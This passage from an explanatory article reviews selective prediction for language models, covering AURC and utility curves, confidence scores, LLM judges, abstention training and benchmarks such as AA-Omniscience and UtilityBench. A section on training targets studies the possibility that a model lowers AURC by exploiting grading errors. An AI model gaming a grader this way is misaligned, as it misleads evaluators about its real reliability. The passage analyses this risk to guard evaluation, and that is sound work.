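|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus (Dawid–Skene) | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| A randomly chosen system for each document, averaged over many draws | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Crowd workers | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.46 |

Jung and Lease conclude that reliable evaluation is possible without expert labels, which is fair for a rough ordering by precision or recall but not for specificity. The estimated scores look better than the rankings, with correlations of at least 0.90 for accuracy, precision and recall. These high correlations are probably due in large part to one very poor system, which had an accuracy of 37% while the other nine ranged from 53% to 70%.

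The consensus ranking was especially unreliable near the top, where the choice between systems usually matters most. It ranked the most precise system fourth and a system with the second-best specificity last. A consensus can underrate a system that is right where the others are wrong, because their outputs don't agree with its answers.

### Testing the ranking with a small sample

A small labelled sample can show whether a label-free ranking holds up. The procedure has five steps:

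1. **State the assumption.** Write down what the ranking depends on, such as calibrated confidence on the new data, independent errors or a mostly correct consensus. Record the ranking and the estimated gap between the models before labelling anything.
2. **Divide the items into coverage bands.** Put each item in the band of the highest position that any of the models gives it. The top band then contains every model's most confident answers.
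3. **Label a random sample from each band.** The people who label the items shouldn't see the models' answers.
4. **Re-estimate the curves.** Weight each labelled item by the number of items in its band divided by the number labelled there, and take its rank from the whole pool. Bootstrap the difference between the models by resampling within each band.
5. **Report the outcome.** The labels may confirm the ranking, reverse it or leave it undecided. Give the number of labels and the interval for the difference in each case.

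Sampling by confidence band helps because mistakes among confident answers distort a label-free estimate the most. In a pool of 10,000 items, a plain random sample of 200 would include about 20 from a given model's most confident tenth. With two models, the top band contains every item in either model's most confident tenth, which is between 1,000 and 2,000 items. Labelling a random 100 of them gives an average of at least 50 from each model's most confident tenth and leaves 100 labels for the rest of the pool.

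Testing the assumption can take far fewer labels than settling the ranking. For the model with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.80, 30 randomly chosen labels would typically reveal six errors. A model that was right 95% of the time would make six or more errors in only about one in 300 such samples. Showing that the other model, with an accuracy of 0.85, is better takes about 460 labels by Kotawala's formula, if both models are wrong on the same 10% of items, only the overconfident one is wrong on another 10%, and only the other is wrong on a further 5%. An evaluator who has only 30 labels should report that the confidence-based ranking failed its check and that the order of the two models is still unknown.

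## Applying the curves to language models

Language models usually answer in free text. A correct answer can be worded in many ways, so the evaluator needs a rule or a judge to mark it. The model doesn't output a single probability that its whole answer is correct, so the evaluator must also choose a confidence score before drawing a curve. Some models decline questions themselves, which fixes their coverage at one value.

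### Marking the answers

The grading rule that takes the least work is exact matching, which compares the answer with a list of accepted ones and rejects right answers whose wording isn't on the list. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, reviewed 150 responses to factual questions. Exact matching had marked 62 of them wrong, but 40 of those were right and three were unclear. All 64 responses it had marked right were right. The sample over-represented some kinds of response, so these counts don't give the error rate for the whole test.

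A second language model can also act as a judge, comparing each answer with a reference answer. Areas from different judges are not comparable. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, three judges marked the same answers from one model, and the model's AURC was 0.51, 0.59 or 0.61 depending on the judge. Computer programs are easier to mark because the evaluator can run them.

### Measuring confidence

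There are several common sources of confidence scores:

- **Token probabilities.** Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens penalises length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer scores 0.73 and a ten-token answer 0.35. Averaging the log probabilities removes this difference.
- **Self-assessment.** The evaluator shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the word "True". This score is called P(True).
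- **Repeated sampling.** The model answers the same question several times, and the score is the share of answers that agree. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning first.
- **A trained probe.** A small classifier learns from labelled examples to predict errors from the model's internal activations.
- **Stated confidence.** The model writes a number between 0 and 1 after its answer.

A second model's probability for the answer can also serve, as in the work of Gorbett and Jana.

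The choice of confidence score can greatly affect AURC. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* tested a model trained only to answer correctly. Its AURC was 0.56 with stated confidence, 0.55 with average log probability and 0.37 with agreement among eight answers. Stated confidence did badly because it was almost always high. In one comparison, it averaged 1.00 on right answers and 0.98 on wrong ones.

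*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) introduces a probe based on how an answer forms inside the model. Each layer adds a vector to a running total, and the successive totals trace a path. The probe uses eleven measurements of this path, such as the size of each step and whether it points towards the endpoint. Another is straightness, the distance between start and end divided by the length of the path, so two equal steps at right angles score 0.71.

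The evaluation covered nine open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five multiple-choice tasks. The probe had a lower AURC than the highest option probability in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The table also includes a more complex probe that uses the full internal states.

| Model and task | Highest option probability | Path probe | Full-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, exam questions | 0.505 | 0.287 | 0.296 |
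| Llama-3.1-8B, document summaries | 0.422 | 0.211 | 0.130 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, exam questions | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading comprehension | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.036 |

The probe's gains over the option probability were largest where the option probability performed worst. However, fitting and tuning the probe required about 8,000 labelled questions for each model and task, while the option probability requires none. In preliminary tests on a task left out of the training data, the probe outperformed the option probability in only some cases.

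### Confidence from scientific evidence

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a language model splits a scientific claim or question into conditions that must hold. A second model, the verifier, scores how strongly each sentence of the evidence supports or contradicts each condition. The system's confidence is the largest gap between support and contradiction across the critical conditions.

The study used this system with six language models. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the error rate fell from about 60% at full coverage to about 50% at a coverage of 0.8. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, it rose:

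| Model | Error rate, full coverage | Error rate, coverage 0.8 | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large | 44.0% | 46.3% | 0.389 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.5% | 56.0% | 0.411 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 56.0% | 59.0% | 0.444 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.0% | 61.9% | 0.429 |
| Mistral-large | 62.5% | 66.3% | 0.443 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 65.0% | 65.6% | 0.464 |

Withholding the least confident fifth of the answers made all six systems less accurate. The AURCs are below the full-coverage error rates, so the confidence score must help at lower coverages. One possible weakness of the score is that a single condition with clear evidence gives the whole answer high confidence, even if the other conditions have no evidence.

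The paper concludes that abstention matters more than the choice of model. Its design can't really test this, because the same verifier supplied the confidence for all six models. On PubMedQA, ranking by AURC instead of accuracy moves DeepSeek-chat from third to fifth and leaves the top two and the last model in place. Every accuracy is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 questions per test, too few to give such a change much weight.

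### When the model itself declines

A model that says "I don't know" has one coverage and one selective accuracy, so it appears as a single point beside the curves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, explain why ordinary scores can't compare such models. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. This doesn't show which model is better at recognising its mistakes, because the second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%.

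Evaluators compare a point with a curve at the point's own coverage. Suppose a fourth model, D, answers six items in the ten-item example and gets five right, for a coverage of 0.6 and a selective accuracy of 0.83. At that coverage, D ties with A, beats C (0.67) and loses to B (1.00). Counting right answers out of all ten would put D last, with 0.5. Comparing its 0.83 with the other models' accuracy at full coverage would put it first. In a bootstrap, D's coverage will vary between samples, so the evaluator should match it again in each one.

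Training a model to abstain can also change its answers. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects by starting from the original model's errors. If that model has error rate r₀, the selective risk after training, at coverage c, is

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

G_ans is the number of errors corrected minus the number of correct answers made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong.

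Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 22.9%. A trained model also declines 30 questions, 24 of which the original model got wrong, but on the other 70 it corrects five errors and introduces one. It has 12 errors in 70 answers, or 17.1%. G_dis is 0.8 in both cases, so the drop from 22.9% to 17.1% comes entirely from better answers. The split is exact, but it depends on whether the original model got each declined question wrong, not on whether the trained model would have.

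Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, which rewards a right answer with 1, a refusal with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, G_dis averaged 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers. Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. At matched coverage, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention methods. The lead over TruthRL is uncertain, since the approach did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

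*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) also found little difference in accuracy between refusals and a threshold. At one setting, it compared about 37 questions that a model chose to answer with the same number selected by P(True), using the same answers. Accuracy was 84.9% with the model's own choice and 88.7% with P(True), but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −4.7 to 10.8 points.

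A high refusal rate alone is not evidence that a model declines the right questions. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. The three models that declined most often also tended to decline more questions about real concepts.

Models can also stop partway through their reasoning. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses a threshold that can end an attempt at any point. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard problems, Phi-3 abandoned 90% of its attempts and was right on 64% of the rest. The best method that decided whether to abstain before the reasoning began reached 34% accuracy.

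### Training the model or training a selector

Terven and colleagues compared two ways of improving abstention in Qwen3-14B, an open model. They used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to say "IDK", or kept its answers unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which ones to show. With a threshold τ, a right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and a refusal zero. The best policy under this scoring is Chow's rule, answering only when the probability of being right is at least τ.

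On 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9%, compared with a threshold on calibrated P(True). The error rate fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. These figures combine two thresholds with very different results:

| τ | P(True): coverage | P(True): error rate | Selector: coverage | Selector: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | about 41% | 16.2% |
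| 0.85 | 0.1% (two answers) | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |

The first row is close to a comparison at matched coverage, and the selector is clearly better.

The results of reinforcement learning varied too much between runs to show that any of the changes tested helped. One variant had an average coverage of 31.0%, almost the same as the selector's, but an error rate of 25.7%. Raising τ in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about two percentage points in the two variants checked, so these models stayed close to a single point on the accuracy-coverage curve. The reinforcement learning models were trained on 504 questions and the selector on 2,000, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning is worse in general.

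On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector's failure AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.65 for P(True). But 43.0% of the answers the selector released were wrong, and its average score was negative, while a system that declines every question scores zero. The selector ordered answers better than P(True) did, but the calibration fitted on TriviaQA didn't hold on NQ-Open, so the thresholds let through too many wrong answers.

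### Rankings of frontier models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests current models on factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its net score runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for declining. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, adopted this kind of scoring because plain accuracy rewards guessing. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

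| Measure | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The ranking therefore depends on whether refusals count. Claude Fable 5.1 has a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly. If we ignore partial answers, its coverage was about 90% and its selective accuracy 76%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply a coverage of about 63% and a selective accuracy of 93%.

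These two points don't show which model has better confidence. Claude Fable 5.1 might also be 93% accurate on its most confident 63% of questions. If Gemini 4 Carbon extended its coverage to 90% and got about a third of the additional questions right, it would match Claude Fable 5.1's total of right answers at that coverage. Deciding between them would require confidence scores and full curves for both models.

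When the benchmark began, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Anthropic led the overall index because its models had low hallucination rates.

### Training a model to lower its AURC

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* uses AURC as a target for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The method is called RLSR, and the model states a confidence with each answer. The main experiments built the reward as follows:

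1. Generate 32 answers to each of 48 questions, or 1,536 in total.
2. Rank all the answers by stated confidence and give each its AURC weight. The weights run from 1/1,536 for the least confident answer to about 7.9 for the most confident.
3. Reward a right answer with its weight, and penalise a wrong answer by the same amount.
4. Subtract the average reward of the 32 answers to the same question, and reinforce the answers that did better than average.

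Plain AURC penalises wrong answers but gives every right answer zero, whatever its confidence. Rewarding right answers changes the average penalty to 2 × AURC − 1, which has the same optimum. If an answer has weight α and is right with probability p, its expected reward is α(2p − 1). Ranking an answer higher therefore raises its expected reward when p is above one half and lowers it when p is below.

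The paper compared RLSR with two other rewards. RLVR rewards correctness alone. RLCR also subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which encourages calibration. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The last column is calibration error on the same kind of question.

| Training | AURC, similar questions | AURC, six other tasks | Calibration error |
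|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| RLVR | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

RLSR had the best AURC, and RLCR had the best calibration. In five repeated runs with more random sampling, RLSR's AURC lead over RLCR on similar questions shrank from 0.07 to 0.03. With training on maths problems instead, the lead was 0.02 on both kinds of test.

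The advantage also depends on the confidence score. RLSR and RLCR were retrained for each score below, and the figures are AURCs on similar questions:

| Training | Stated confidence | Average log probability | Agreement among eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

A model trained only for accuracy, using agreement among its answers as the score, did better than RLSR using stated confidence. Agreement requires eight times as many answers, so RLSR's main benefit is a useful score from a single answer.

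The researchers also tested the models on medical exam questions, choosing a threshold that gave at least 75% accuracy on a validation set. Of the 1,273 test questions, RLSR answered 38 and got 30 right (78.9%), while RLCR answered 18 and got 13 right (72.2%). If one more of RLCR's 18 answers had been right, it would have passed the target too, so the test is weak evidence about which method controls errors better.

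### Whether a training target is still a good test

A measure can stop tracking quality once models are trained to improve it. AURC is partly protected from this because raising every confidence score equally doesn't change the order of the answers. On new questions, a model can improve its AURC only by giving more correct answers, ranking its answers better by confidence, or exploiting grading errors.

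Marking mistakes may account for part of RLSR's lead. On four of the other tasks, its AURC was lower than RLCR's by 0.04 with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, 0.02 with Qwen2.5-32B and 0.01 with gpt-oss-20b. Programming problems avoid this issue because a program either passes its tests or fails. On these problems, RLSR's AURC was 0.34, compared with 0.37 for RLVR and 0.40 for RLCR, although none of the models had trained on code in these experiments. This is good evidence that marking mistakes don't explain all of RLSR's improvement.

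AURC can still be used to test models trained on it if the questions are new and the marking doesn't share the training reward's faults. But we should expect these models to lead on the measure they were trained on, so other measures should count for more than usual. The paper also reports accuracy at coverages of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50, but these come from the same curve as AURC, so they are hardly independent of it. AUGRC, calibration error and coverage at a fixed error rate would show more about what the training made worse.

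### When some errors cost more than others

*UtilityBench* proves that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, two systems can have the same AURC even if one of them makes its most harmful errors, such as wrong drug doses, with the highest confidence.

Suppose that in the ten-item example a right answer scores 1, a withheld answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −10 on three of the items and −1 on the other seven. Model B gets all three high-penalty items wrong. Model A gets one high-penalty item and one low-penalty item wrong, and these two errors can fall at positions 2 and 10 in either order.

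The utility curve plots the average score over all ten items as the model answers more of them. In the area under this curve, each answer's score has the same weight as an error at that position has in AUGRC. That weight is 0.085 at position 2 and 0.005 at position 10, and A's right answers have a total weight of 0.41. If the error that scores −1 is at position 2 and the one that scores −10 is at position 10, the area is 0.41 − 0.085 − 10 × 0.005 = 0.275. Swapping the two errors changes the area to 0.41 − 10 × 0.085 − 0.005 = −0.445.

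| Model | AURC (lower is better) | AUGRC with costs as the loss (lower is better) | Utility area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cheap error at position 2 | 0.203 | 0.135 | 0.275 |
| A, costly error at position 2 | 0.203 | 0.855 | −0.445 |
| B | 0.065 | 0.450 | 0.005 |

The two versions of A have the same AURC, and B's is better, but the first version of A has higher utility than B. AUGRC gives the same order as utility here once the costs replace right-or-wrong scoring, so the main problem is the loss rather than the area. Ranking by cost-weighted risk alone can still mislead, because it ignores the benefit of right answers. It would put an answer that is probably wrong but harmless ahead of one that is probably right but slightly riskier.

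The benchmark has 15,000 questions. Half have answers, and a model should refuse the other half, for instance because they lack information or rest on a false premise. Language models compared four questions at a time and picked the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. A statistical model converted these choices into penalties for wrong answers, with a median of 2. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the ranking by penalty had a rank correlation of 0.71 with a ranking based on the judgements of 25 people.

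*UtilityBench* charges C for refusing an answerable question. If a wrong answer costs L, answering is best when the probability of being right is at least

(L − C) / (1 + L).

C is 2 by default, so this minimum is 0.86 for L = 20 and 0.5 for L = 5. It is zero for L = 2, so a model that knows a question is answerable should always guess. Model rankings changed little when C was between 0.5 and 4 but substantially when it was 16 or more.

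Of 20 models, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered the largest share of answerable questions (75.0%) but ranked 14th on UtilityAUC, the utility area rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked first, although it correctly answered only 61.7%. It refused 91.9% of the questions that called for a refusal, compared with 62.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unequal penalties may explain only a small part of the ranking, since a plain average of the correct-answer and correct-refusal percentages puts the same eight models at the top.

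The main ranking also measures little about confidence, because it scored each response only as an answer or a refusal. Each model was again a single point. On a sample of 3,000 questions, ordering responses by stated confidence raised UtilityAUC by 0.029 to 0.065 for the five models tested. Extra reasoning before the answer had a less consistent effect, changing UtilityAUC by −0.057 to 0.033 across the four models tested. All four became more accurate on answerable questions but refused fewer unanswerable ones.

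### When the judge and the score both depend on length

Random mistakes in marking answers make confidence scores look more alike, but mistakes that correlate with a particular score can make it look better than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found this problem with answer length. Many confidence scores fall as answers get longer, and some marking rules, including ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference, also favour short answers.

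Suppose a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, and 60% of each are right. A marking rule recognises every right short answer but only half of the right long ones, and it never accepts a wrong answer. It then marks 30 short and 15 long answers as right. Compare two scores:

| Confidence score | True failure AUROC | Measured failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| High for short answers, low for long ones | 0.50 | 0.65 |
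| High for 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, whatever their length | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The first score contains no information about correctness but wins the comparison. More questions would only make this false result look more certain.

The same happened with real data. Answer length alone did about as well as proper confidence scores when the marking relied on word overlap or the similarity of the texts' numerical representations, but it came last when a language model did the marking.

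An evaluator can include answer length among the scores being compared and treat a strong result for it as a warning that the judge's errors may depend on length. People can then mark a random sample of short and long answers to measure the judge's error rate on each. Comparing scores within groups of answers of similar length also helps, because length then has little effect on the judge's marks or the scores.
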